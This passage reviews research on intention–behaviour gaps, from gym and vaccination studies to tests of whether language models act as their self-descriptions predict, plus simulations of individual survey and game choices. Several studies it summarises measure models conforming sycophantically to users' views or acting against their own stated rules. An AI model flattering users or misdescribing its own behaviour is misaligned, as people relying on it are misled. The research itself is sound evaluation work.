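One explanation is that people overvalue the present, which economists call present bias. In the standard model, people give full weight to today's costs and benefits and multiply everything later by a factor below 1, written β (beta). The model also includes ordinary discounting over time, which is negligible over a single day. Suppose that a gym visit costs 6 units of effort on the day and brings a health benefit of 8 later, and that β is 0.7:

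- Planned a day ahead, the visit is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4.
- On the day, it is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4.

The day before, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the woman sincerely intends to go. On the day, the effort counts in full while the benefit is still discounted, so she stays at home. She hasn't forgotten anything or learned anything new. With these numbers, she would go only if β were at least 0.75.

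If she does not foresee this reversal, she will expect to go often, and the monthly fee will look like a bargain. Economists call such a person naive. But someone who does foresee it might choose the same contract, because a fee at each visit would give her another reason to stay at home. So members who pay too much per visit have not necessarily misjudged how often they would go.

Late cancellations help to distinguish naive members from those who understood their own bias. On average, monthly members let 2.3 full months pass between their last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. Cancelling takes a little effort now and saves money later, so a naive member can keep putting it off while intending to do it tomorrow. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that naive members with a β of 0.7 would delay about as long as real members did, including the fifth who waited at least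 four months. Members who understood their bias would cancel within about 15 days, even with a stronger bias (a β of 0.5). The economists chose 0.7 because it fitted the delays, so the match doesn't independently confirm their explanation, but other studies of real behaviour have put β between 0.5 and 0.8.

Other possible explanations are that members forget to cancel or that sales staff push them towards the monthly contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier reply that neither explains why gym users overestimate their visits, but the only direct evidence of this overestimation is the small mall survey. They also acknowledge that people who overestimate how efficiently they will get things done would behave the same way as people with naive present bias. The records therefore support over-optimism about future behaviour more firmly than they support any one cause.

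Present bias would at least explain why choosing days and times for gym visits did not increase attendance in the experiment by Carrera and colleagues. A timetable reminds people to go but does not reduce the effort of going on the day.

### Vaccination

The gap between intention and behaviour can be larger for vaccination than for gym visits, even though vaccination needs little sustained effort and isn't repeated every month. In January 2010, just before the new swine flu vaccine became available to the general public, Liao, Cowling and colleagues asked adults in Hong Kong how likely they were to have it (*Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, 2011). Of the 896 people they reached again two months later, 67 had said they were likely, very likely or certain to have the vaccine, but only 7 of the 896 reported having had it. Even if all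 7 were among the 67, about 90 per cent of those who expected to be vaccinated had not been.

The vaccination figures come from what people said in telephone interviews, not from medical records. If some people falsely claimed to have been vaccinated, the true gap between intention and behaviour is even larger. A vaccination register could also have covered the more than 500 people who answered the first survey but not the second.

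Circumstances probably account for some of the gap. The epidemic had faded by the previous November, people outside the priority groups had to pay, and the local media had linked the vaccine to two serious medical events. Most people who gave reasons for not getting vaccinated said the risk from the disease was low, and many feared side effects. But people already had these concerns when Liao and colleagues asked about their intentions, so new information cannot easily explain the whole gap.

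### Past behaviour or stated intention

Past behaviour predicts best when people repeat the same act in similar conditions, because the same habits and circumstances still apply. Among gym members paying the full monthly fee, average attendance fell from 5.5 visits in the second month to 4.3 in the sixth. A forecast of no change would have been too high, but much closer than the 9.5 visits that people in the mall expected.

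A person's past purchases can be a misleading guide to occasional ones, since a household that bought a car last month is less likely to need one this month. Last year's total sales may still be a good guide to this year's, but they don't show that many households are about to postpone buying. Intentions can show this, which helps to explain why they improved the forecasts of Armstrong and colleagues but were weaker than past behaviour in the voting studies. The forecasters still needed records of past purchases to work out how far to discount the intentions.

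A new vaccine has no record of past uptake. The nearest substitute is whether someone has had a seasonal flu vaccine, but Liao and colleagues found that this was only weakly linked to the intention to have the new one. Only seven people in their study had the new vaccine, too few to show reliably whether intention or past seasonal vaccination better predicted uptake.

When a person's past behaviour and stated intentions are both known, the voting data suggest starting with the behaviour and adjusting for the intentions. Among people who had voted in neither of the two general elections before 2008, 65 per cent of those who said they were almost certain to vote did so, compared with 32 per cent of those who said they would not. Stated intentions therefore helped predict turnout even among people with the same voting history. Similarly, asking customers what they plan to buy next can still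 be useful when their shopping logs are available, as in studies that give these logs to language models.

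## Tests of whether a language model acts as it says it will

To test whether a language model acts as it says it will, a researcher can ask about its traits, its values or what it expects to do, then give it a task in which it may or may not act in line with its answers. One example is a card game in which a cautious player would stop early. The researcher can create a situation a minute after asking about it and repeat the test hundreds of times, whereas psychologists may wait months to find out whether people did what they intended.

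Researchers can give the model the task in the same conversation as the questions or in a new one. In the same conversation, the model produces its next output from text that includes the questions and its answers, while a new conversation includes neither. Researchers cannot remove the questions in this way for people, who may remember a questionnaire for weeks. A new conversation is also closer to ordinary use, because a company that questions a model before release will not put the answers into every customer's conversation.

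Correlations between stated intentions and behaviour do not always compare the same things. Studies of people compare individuals with stronger and weaker intentions, while studies of models may compare different models, different characters played by one model, or repeated runs of one model with changed settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A correlation across runs shows that one model's answers and actions vary together, but it does not measure differences between people.

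### Personality questionnaires

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 assistant models one questionnaire on self-regulation and another on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The answers looked like those of coherent personalities. Six of the assistants were compared with versions from before their assistant training, and the assistants' answers varied at least 40 per cent less. Their traits also correlated much as they do in people, with more conscientious answers accompanying higher self-regulation. According to the paper's lay summary, training also made the self-descriptions more socially desirable.

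The researchers adapted the behavioural tasks from psychology. In the card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, given that good cards earned points and bad ones lost points. Other tasks measured stereotyping and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy on factual questions. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to conform to a user's opinion, the researchers had the model resolve a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing view.

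Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction known from people, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. For Qwen3 235B, 82 per cent of all links ran in the human direction, more than chance would explain. The figures for GPT-4o (68 per cent) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64 per cent) were not clearly different from chance.

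The 52 per cent figure measures how closely the models resemble people, so it does not show how well their answers predict their behaviour. If a model reliably conformed less when its answers were more agreeable, a researcher could still predict its behaviour from those answers. The small share of statistically significant links between answers and behaviour is better evidence that the questionnaires are a poor guide to what the models do.

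Han and colleagues also instructed the models to play an agreeable person or a self-controlled one, and checked whether they could detect the persona from the results. A one-standard-deviation rise in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had been given the agreeable persona by 37 to 81, depending on the wording of the prompt. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied those odds by at most 1.4. The self-controlled persona was likewise detectable from the questionnaire but not from the card game.

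These results have two limits. The study included no reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. The Big Five traits are also a weak test of consistency. Even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific act rarely exceeds 0.20, so a model could be as consistent as a person and still score badly on this test.

### Questions about a specific act

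*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, addressed the second problem. It compared the Big Five with questions about the specific act being tested, based on the theory of planned behaviour. A Big Five item describes someone as cautious in general, while the new items were about flipping cards carefully in a particular game. The study tested 11 models on four tasks much like the earlier ones.

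Each set of questions came in two versions that described opposite policies. For sycophancy, one version was about relying on independent judgement and the other about deferring when uncertain. The researchers ran both versions under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and general instructions, which gave about 54 runs per model and task. They never told the model to be consistent, and while it answered the questions, they did not tell it that a task would follow.

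When a model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, the correlation between its answers and its behaviour averaged 0.25 across the four tasks, or 0.40 excluding the implicit-bias task. Big Five personality traits barely predicted behaviour under the same conditions. For each of the three tasks other than implicit bias, the best trait had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, 3 were statistically significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance.

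The correlation averaged 0.40 but varied widely between models. Over all four tasks, it was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.72 for Qwen3 235B, but −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose behaviour tended to contradict its answers. The comparison with the Big Five used whichever question type worked best for each task, which inflates the results for both questionnaires. This inflation cannot explain a difference as large as the one for honesty, where the correlation was 0.67 with the specific questions.

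Leaving out implicit bias is defensible, because the researchers included it to check the limits of the theory, which covers deliberate acts and not automatic associations. But they also treat the result for that task, a correlation of −0.59, as what the theory predicts. In runs where models expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, they produced more stereotyped associations. The researchers compare this with people who try hard to suppress a bias and show more of it. In people, however, the correlation between stated and implicit bias is usually weak and positive, at about 0.15 to 0.25, and reverses only occasionally, so a strong reversal is not a human-like result.

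Kocielnik and colleagues describe the average of 0.40 as reaching the human level. The figures are similar, but the human correlations come from different people whose behaviour researchers usually measured days or months after asking them. The model figure comes from repeated runs of one model, with the questions still in its context. It is fairer to compare the human correlations with the model's results from separate conversations.

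### A stable cause or an echo of the conversation

A model's answers about itself could match its behaviour because both have a common cause. For example, training may have made the model both endorse modest claims and express little confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The match should then remain when the behaviour is tested in a new conversation. Alternatively, earlier text in the conversation may influence later output, an effect psychologists call priming. For example, a model may be more likely to stick to its first answer if the conversation already contains a statement about relying on independent judgement. The match should then disappear when that text is removed.

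| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas | Behaviour repeated across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | 0.98 |

The first three columns of figures give the correlation between answers and behaviour. The last column shows how a model's behaviour with the questions in the conversation correlates with its behaviour without them, under the same settings.

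For sycophancy, the evidence suggests that the questionnaire primed the models' behaviour. Their answers to the questions were fairly similar in both kinds of conversation, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour changed. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation between behaviour in the two kinds of conversation was −0.96, meaning that the settings under which it conformed most with the questionnaire present were those under which it conformed least without it. A safety test that asked about sycophancy and measured it in the same conversation would therefore have partly measured the effect of its own questions.

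Honesty and implicit bias are better candidates for a common cause, because their correlations persisted after the separation. But only 2 of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across all tasks. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The question–behaviour effect can last for months in people, but in the models the effect on sycophancy depended on the earlier questions and answers still being in the conversation. Because a fresh conversation removes both, the experiment cannot show whether the researchers' questions or the models' own answers primed the models.

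Reasoning that a model wrote for one situation can change its choice in another. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, researchers took a model's reasoning for one move in a grid world and placed it after the description of a different situation. When forced to choose, the model gave the move that matched this reasoning an average probability of 60 to 67 per cent. The move it had originally made in that situation got 13 to 17 per cent. The researchers also added single sentences asserting that the model's second choice was correct. These always changed the preferred move when the model's probability for its eventual move had been below 70 per cent, and did so in 62.5 per cent of cases when it had been at least 95 per cent. A neutral sentence changed the move in about 10 per cent of cases.

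### What a persona changes

A persona might give a model the stable identity that changing the temperature and random seed does not. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with 30 character descriptions that varied in occupation, background and personality. The personas made questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task, and more varied between characters in half of them.

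With personas, the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour became weaker in the two models that had kept it in separate conversations, and it did not return in any model that had lost it. This is a serious problem for simulating people. A researcher who checks only the questionnaires would see 30 distinct and stable characters, but their choices might differ much less, or in ways unrelated to their answers.

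Direct instructions about behaviour sometimes work better than general descriptions. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) told two Gemma 4 models to adopt the behaviour they showed least often on each of 23 aspects of everyday assistance. In the larger model, the requested behaviour rose on average from 3.6 to 23.0 per cent of cases. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5 to 98.4 per cent, but citing sources throughout an answer rose only from 4.1 to 6.6 per cent. A persona prompt that changes a character's tone may therefore barely change how it gathers information.

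### Whether the answers describe the model at all

Song and colleagues studied more recent models than Kocielnik and colleagues did, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models helped simulated users with tasks such as limiting a child's screen time. The researchers recorded, for instance, whether a model asked questions before answering and what it did when a user's requirements conflicted. They also asked 14 of the models to choose the description that best fitted their usual behaviour.

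The self-descriptions matched the most common observed behaviour on 50.9 per cent of the aspects, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 69.6 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to chance at 34.8 per cent. Haiku had been the most consistent model in the same-conversation tests of Kocielnik and colleagues, which suggests that a model that does well on one kind of task will not necessarily do well on another.

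Song and colleagues built a behavioural profile of each model from half of the tasks, and could match it to the same model's profile from the other half about 90 per cent of the time. The models' habits were consistent enough to identify them, so erratic behaviour does not explain the poor match between their self-descriptions and what they did.

Random guessing is also an easy standard to beat, because a model could do better by describing a typical assistant. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests this possibility. Models' answers about themselves scored 0.24 at predicting their own behaviour. Answers to the same questions about capable AI agents in general scored 0.28 at predicting that behaviour, and other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35. Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. Training a model on records of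 its own behaviour could improve its predictions, but the training also changed the behaviour.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire designed for language models instead of people, but the models' self-ratings still matched their behaviour poorly. Human raters and automated judges largely agreed on which models were more guarded, while the models' own ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings. Self-rated wordiness had a correlation of 0.12 with the number of words produced, although with 25 models the true figure could be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.47. Words can be counted without a judge, so disagreement about what wordiness means cannot easily explain the low correlation.

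### Role-played people in a trust game

Most of the tests so far concern a model's answers about itself. Simulations of people also raise the question of whether a model plays people the way it expects them to behave. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* with the Trust Game. A player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The partner receives three times that amount and decides how much to return.

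Three models played the sender as 50 invented people who differed in age, education, politics, personality and other attributes. Separately, the researchers asked each model how an attribute would affect trust or the amount sent, for example which age group would send the most. They ranked the groups by how much the simulated people sent and compared this order with the predicted one. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table shows the median correlation over nine attributes.

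| What the model received | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about trust, game not mentioned | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Question about trust, game explained | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Question about dollars sent, game explained | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Its own predictions, added to the role-play instructions | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Explaining the game before asking about trust did not improve the match between prediction and simulation. Mannekote and colleagues write that asking about dollars produced more accurate rankings, but their figures clearly support this only for Gemma. Asking about dollars also led the models to exaggerate the importance of attributes. The share of the variation in transfers explained by openness differed by about 55 percentage points between prediction and simulation. The ranking scores are rough, since an attribute with two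 values, such as US citizenship, can score only 1 or −1.

The last row of the table is another case of earlier words influencing later acts. When given their own predictions, the two Llama models followed them more closely in role-play, but Gemma's role-play no longer matched its predictions. The researchers also supplied altered predictions to test whether they could impose a theory on the simulation. The correlation between the imposed order and the simulated transfers ranged from −0.14 to 0.40, so telling a model that older people are more generous does not reliably make its older characters send more money.

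These comparisons test a model's general expectations about groups, but another experiment came closer to testing a stated intention. The model, playing one person, forecast how much it would send to a partner in each round. The partner always returned a fixed amount of $1, $3 or $5, or everything available if that was less. The average error grew almost steadily as the number of rounds rose from one to six, except for Llama 3.1 8B with partners who returned $3 or $5, where it stayed level or fell slightly.

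The error could grow because small errors accumulate, which is a simpler explanation than the simulation drifting away from a plan as a person might. The first transfer depends only on the character and the rules, whereas the sixth also depends on five earlier exchanges. All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, and Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models might be more consistent. The study also had no human players, so it could show that a simulation contradicted its own forecasts, but not whether the forecast or the simulated transfer was closer to what people do.

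### Where the break occurs

Poker lets researchers check each step between a model's reasoning and its action. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models estimate their chance of winning a hand and compare it with the pot odds, the share of the final pot that a player must pay to stay in. If the pot holds 50 chips and a player must add 10 to stay in, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. The models then stated a decision and made their move.

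In Wang's tests, the models almost always made the move they had just stated. When they had to give their decision on a separate line in a fixed form, the move contradicted it in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang instead used a simple program to extract the decision from Haiku's and Gemini's free text, the apparent rate of contradiction was 22 to 26 per cent. The program often picked up a move that the model had mentioned and rejected, so an apparent gap between stated and actual moves can come from misreading the model's text.

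The errors arose earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42 per cent chance of winning against pot odds of 0.167. Under the rule it had just restated, it should have raised, but it decided to call, which means paying only enough to stay in, and described the hand as marginal. Haiku broke its own rule in this way 218 times, and was too cautious in 99.5 per cent of those cases. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without commenting on the quality of the hand, reduced such errors from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner made them much less often, and its mistakes came mostly from poor estimates and close decisions.

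The near-perfect agreement between decision and move is weaker evidence of follow-through than it seems, because both appeared in the same reply. Nothing could happen between them to change the outcome, as it could between a person's plan to run next Tuesday and the run itself.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* compared the actions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, with its internal representations. The model had to fetch a key and reach a goal in a grid world. The researchers estimated from its internal activity where it represented itself as being and how much it valued each position. They defined the gap as the value lost by making the actual move instead of the best one according to those estimates. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when they forced the model to move before any reasoning and 0.268 when it moved after reasoning.

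Reasoning did not narrow the gap by giving the model a clearer picture of its position. The researchers could read the model's exact position from its activity in 34.8 per cent of cases before reasoning but only 13.1 per cent after it. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved that way anyway. Its preferred move usually settled about halfway through the reasoning. Only 14 of the 682 changes of preferred move coincided with a change in whether its reports about the situation were correct.

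The two averages make the size of the reduction look more certain than it is. The researchers fitted separate models of value before and after reasoning, so the figures may not be on quite the same scale. The fitted values predicted only 29.2 per cent of moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, while random guessing among the four directions would predict 25 per cent. The collisions with a wall are simpler evidence that correct information does not always determine the move, but there were only three.

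Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a mismatch between models' general self-ratings and their choices in particular situations. They reworded 155 statements from psychological questionnaires as descriptions of the advice a model gives, and wrote matching scenarios. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked her savings or work schedule. All the human raters preferred to wait, while Grok 4 recommended booking.

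To compare models' self-ratings with their advice, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios on which people disagreed, so that a model could not simply follow an obvious norm. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The scenarios may have made impulsiveness attractive, so this is not strictly a contradiction. A more telling result is that self-ratings often did not predict which models would give more impulsive advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably go with more advice that matched it, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

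The behaviour in that study was advice to someone else, given in at most two sentences and with no option to remain neutral. Models, like people, may recommend risks that they would not take, but this cannot explain the mismatch because the self-ratings were also about giving advice.

### Why an inconsistent model does not reproduce the human gap

People often fail to do what they intend, but a simulation reproduces this gap between intention and behaviour only if its failures occur in the same people, in the same situations and in the same direction. A model that acts against its own statements is therefore not necessarily more realistic than one that always follows them. The same-conversation average of 0.40 is almost identical to the correlation of 0.41 between intention and exercise in the meta-analysis by Yang, Li and Liu, but this similarity does not show that the failures match.

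In the earlier invented group of 100 people, 40 of the 80 who intended to exercise did so, as did 2 of the other 20. A simulation could give everyone the correct intention and then choose 40 of the 80 intenders at random to fail. It would predict the right number of successful intenders, but on average it would be right about only half of the 80 individuals, no better than tossing a coin for each. This may be good enough for planning the size of a gym, but it is of no use for deciding whom to send a reminder.

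A simulation can also have the right number of mismatches but predict the wrong number of people exercising. In the example, 42 people act against their intention, 40 by failing to exercise and 2 by exercising. If 22 simulated intenders fail to exercise and all 20 non-intenders exercise, there are again 42 mismatches, but the simulation predicts that 78 people will exercise, when only 42 do. In real studies of exercise, nearly all the mismatches are people who intended to act and did not. The models' mismatches do not share a common direction. Haiku was too cautious when it broke its rules in poker, while the advice in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues was often more impulsive than the self-ratings implied.

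People and models also depart from their stated intentions in different situations. People fail when an act takes effort, when something more tempting comes up, or when they forget. The models' behaviour changed when the conversation included a questionnaire or when they were told not to comment on a poker hand. A person may forget Tuesday's session and remember Thursday's, but a model loses the whole plan in a new conversation and usually has all of it available in a continued one.

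A model's answers may also vary too little to reproduce the mix of people who do and don't follow through on their intentions. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers to dilemmas that divided people evenly agreed, on average, more than 90 per cent of the time. The models they tested were not given personas. Adding personas might increase variety, but the results of Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that more varied self-descriptions don't necessarily lead to matching differences in behaviour.

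Making simulated people perfectly consistent would not make them realistic, since real people don't always do what they say they will. To find out whether a simulation correctly predicts who will fail to follow through, researchers have to compare its choices with those of the individuals it represents.

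## Simulated individuals compared with the people they represent

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared 1,052 US adults with simulations of them. In November 2026 they released a much revised version, in which they replaced GPT-4o with the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and rated the simulations' predictions of behaviour less favourably. The study covers both survey answers and incentivised choices, so it can show whether a simulation that predicts one well also predicts the other well.

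### Interviews, surveys and a repeat session

Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which read out scripted questions and added its own follow-up questions. The script, which sociologists had written for an earlier study called the American Voices Project, covered the participant's life story, family, health, politics, work and household budget. Using somebody else's script kept Park and colleagues from tailoring the interview to their tests. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a Big Five personality questionnaire, and played five games for money. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

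Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant using five kinds of prompt: demographics, the participant's own short self-description (the persona prompt), their other survey answers, the interview transcript, or the survey answers and transcript combined. None of the prompts included the participant's choices in the games.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (MAE) | Correlation across people within a game |
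|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 0.39 | – |
| Sample mean for everyone | – | 0.28 | – |
| Demographic prompt | 60.4% | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Persona prompt | 59.7% | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Survey prompt | 69.3% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Interview prompt | 69.4% | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Combined prompt | 72.8% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The survey results cover 150 questions. The researchers had excluded another 27 because the interview asked almost the same thing.

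### Survey answers

Richer self-reports improved the survey predictions. The combined prompt closed about 65 per cent of the gap between the demographic prompt and people's own consistency. It also did as well as a conventional statistical model trained on about 840 other participants' answers to each question (72.6 per cent), although the language model was given no one's answer to the question it was predicting.

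The demographic prompt was only slightly more accurate than giving everyone the sample's most common answer. On 132 of the questions, the most common answer was right 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent for the demographic prompt and 71.8 per cent for the combined prompt. Dividing scores by retest consistency, as was done for the 85 per cent from 2024, raises this baseline too. Participants repeated 78.8 per cent of their own answers to these questions, so giving everyone the most common answer would score 73 per cent (57.2 / 78.8).

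The interviews helped partly because they contained many of the answers. The researchers found that the transcript stated the answer to about 10 per cent of a person's survey questions, and stated or implied it for 41 per cent. An example of an implied answer is that someone who mentions having been on disability for 17 years almost certainly has no supervisor at work. Taking answers from the transcript is legitimate, but it only works for subjects the interview covered.

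### The paid games

In one game, participants divided $5 between themselves and another participant. In the Trust Game, senders started with $3, and everyone also played the partner's role, which counted as a separate game. In the public goods game, four people each had $4 and could put money into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players earned $6 each if both cooperated and $4 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned $2 and the other earned $8. One of the games would determine the participants' bonus, but they did not know which.

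The additional information, two hours of interview and about 200 survey answers, did not make the predictions more accurate. The average error was 0.27 with the demographic prompt and 0.29 with the combined prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. The combined prompt was also no more accurate than predicting the sample mean for everyone, which gave an average error of 0.28.

How predictable the choices look depends on which correlation is used. Park and colleagues mainly compare each person's five choices with the five simulated ones. This correlation was 0.56 with the demographic prompt, 0.45 with the combined prompt and 0.90 for participants' own repeat choices. But a simulation that does not distinguish between players can still score well if it reflects that people generally give up a larger share of their money in some games than in others. Comparing different people within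 the same game removes that advantage, and the correlations fall to 0.04 with the demographic prompt, 0.11 with the combined prompt and 0.44 for participants' repeat choices. The richer prompts do slightly better on this measure, but a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variance in choices.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the interviews brought the simulated cooperation rate much closer to the real one but made the individual predictions less accurate. Sixty-four per cent of participants cooperated. With the demographic prompt, 98 per cent of the simulated people cooperated, and the error was 0.37, mostly from participants who had not cooperated. With the interview prompt, 75 per cent cooperated, but the error rose to 0.40. Most of the simulated people who did not cooperate represented someone who had. This game accounts for more than half of the difference in average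 error between the two prompts.

The model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned, Qwen3.5-27B, did slightly better. With interviews and surveys in the prompt, its error in the games was 0.24, the lowest of any simulation, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A version that received only demographics gave every participant an identical answer in each game and still had an error of 0.25. But on the survey, the model with interviews and surveys matched 75.2 per cent of answers, so the training had not made its answers uniform in general.

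Predicting the same value for everyone can beat predicting the sample mean, because the mean is not always the best single guess. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, predicting 0.64 for everyone is wrong by 0.36 for each person who cooperated and by 0.64 for each person who did not, or 0.46 on average. Predicting 1 for everyone gives an average error of 0.36. A method that uses no information about individuals can therefore reach at least 0.25 across the five games, and none of the prompted simulations did that well. But the prompted simulations had a harder task because, unlike the fine-tuned model, they had no information about how other participants had played.

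### Hyper-rationality and default choices

Park and colleagues attribute the poor results in the games to hyper-rationality, the tendency of simulated people to choose more rationally than real people do. To measure it, they first worked out which choice would have earned a participant the most, given how the others actually played. In most of the games, this was the selfish choice, which meant giving nothing, returning nothing, contributing nothing to the pot or betraying the partner. But in the Trust Game, sending everything would have earned the most, because partners returned 47 per cent of the tripled amount, or about $1.41 for every dollar sent.

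For each of the five games, the researchers then calculated how much closer the average simulated choice was to the most profitable choice than the average real choice was. They scored a game as zero if the simulated average was further away, then averaged the five scores. The result was 0.042 with the demographic prompt, 0.043 with the combined prompt and 0.013 for the participants' own second session. Richer self-reports therefore did not reduce this distortion, although they substantially reduced the other seven the researchers measured.

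"Hyper-rationality" is a misleading name for much of this result. Simulated people contributed 56 per cent of their money to the common pot with either prompt, while real people contributed 74 per cent. That difference of 0.18 adds 0.036 to the five-game average, so this one game accounts for most of the score. In the Trust Game, simulated people sent about half of their money and real people sent 68 per cent, which was the more profitable choice. Simulated people also cooperated more than real people in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The fine-tuned model had almost the same score, 0.044, for nearly the opposite reason. It sent 90 per cent in the Trust Game, which raised its score, and also contributed 90 per cent to the common pot.

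The model's default choices explain the averages better. When Opus 5.5 received no information about a person, it sent half the money in the Trust Game, contributed half in the public goods game and always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the first two games, the simulated people's average stayed close to half whatever the prompt contained. The richer prompts moved the average far from the default only in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

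### How the reading changed after 2024

The 2024 version presented the results on the games more favourably. It reported a correlation of 0.66 for the interview simulations after dividing by the participants' own consistency, which looks like a moderate success. In an additional test with 100 participants, simulations built from survey answers and other responses scored only 0.31, which seemed to show that interviews were the better source. The researchers reported that the average error hardly differed between kinds of prompt, but they drew no conclusion from this, and the abstract did not mention the games. In the 2026 version, they write that richer self-reports did not improve accuracy on the games and that no prompted simulation did better than the sample mean.

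The interpretation changed more than the evidence did. The interview simulations had an average error of 0.28 with both GPT-4o and Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 matched about four percentage points more of the survey answers. The most important addition is the correlation across people within each game, which averages about 0.09 for the original GPT-4o simulations. Those simulations barely distinguished generous players from selfish ones, although a reader who saw only the 0.66 would have expected them to. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, so the less favourable reading does not serve their commercial interests.

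### Why the interviews did not help

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but may not show how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. They cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation increased generosity more among self-interested people than among those who were already generous. Two people could therefore describe similar values in an interview but respond differently to the same incentive. This explanation is plausible, particularly because people's answers to hypothetical questions can differ from their choices when the stakes are real.

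A simpler possibility is that the interviews contained hardly anything relevant to the games, since a person may talk at length about rent, debts and savings without revealing whether she would share $5 with a stranger. The researchers had a model search 200 participants' transcripts for evidence of how they would play. It found no direct statements of this, and found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for the survey questions.

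The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because no participants answered hypothetical versions of the games. If the simulations predicted hypothetical answers well but paid choices badly, the incentives would be a likely cause. If they predicted both badly, the interviews probably lacked the necessary information.

The games are also few and unfamiliar, and people made each choice only once per session. When a subsample of 200 participants repeated the games two weeks later, they made the same choice in only 53 per cent of cases. A personality score averages eight to ten answers, so one odd answer matters less. Averaging many decisions about sharing money might give a more predictable measure of generosity. But participants' inconsistency cannot explain most of the simulations' failure, because participants' earlier choices had a correlation of 0.44 with their later ones,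 four times the figure for the best simulations.

The model's default choices can explain why simulated people contributed too little on average, but they explain less convincingly why the model failed to distinguish between individuals. After fine-tuning moved the model far from those defaults, it still gave nearly everyone the same answer. This is consistent with the interviews and surveys lacking useful information, but it is not conclusive, because taking only the model's most likely answer can hide small differences in the probabilities it assigns for different people.

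Of these explanations, missing information has the most direct support. Park and colleagues propose two additions that would address it: questions in which people divide imaginary sums between themselves and others, and records of behaviour, such as everyday computer use. The questions would be closer to the games than anything in the interview, but the choices would still be hypothetical.

### Predicting answers about privacy

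*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) is a benchmark for simulating individuals' answers about privacy. People who say they worry about privacy often share personal data anyway, which researchers call the privacy paradox. The benchmark contains 9,400 answers from five published studies of chatbots and AI agents, with 200 people from each study. It compares each simulated answer with that of the person being simulated, unlike experiments that compare simulated groups with real ones.

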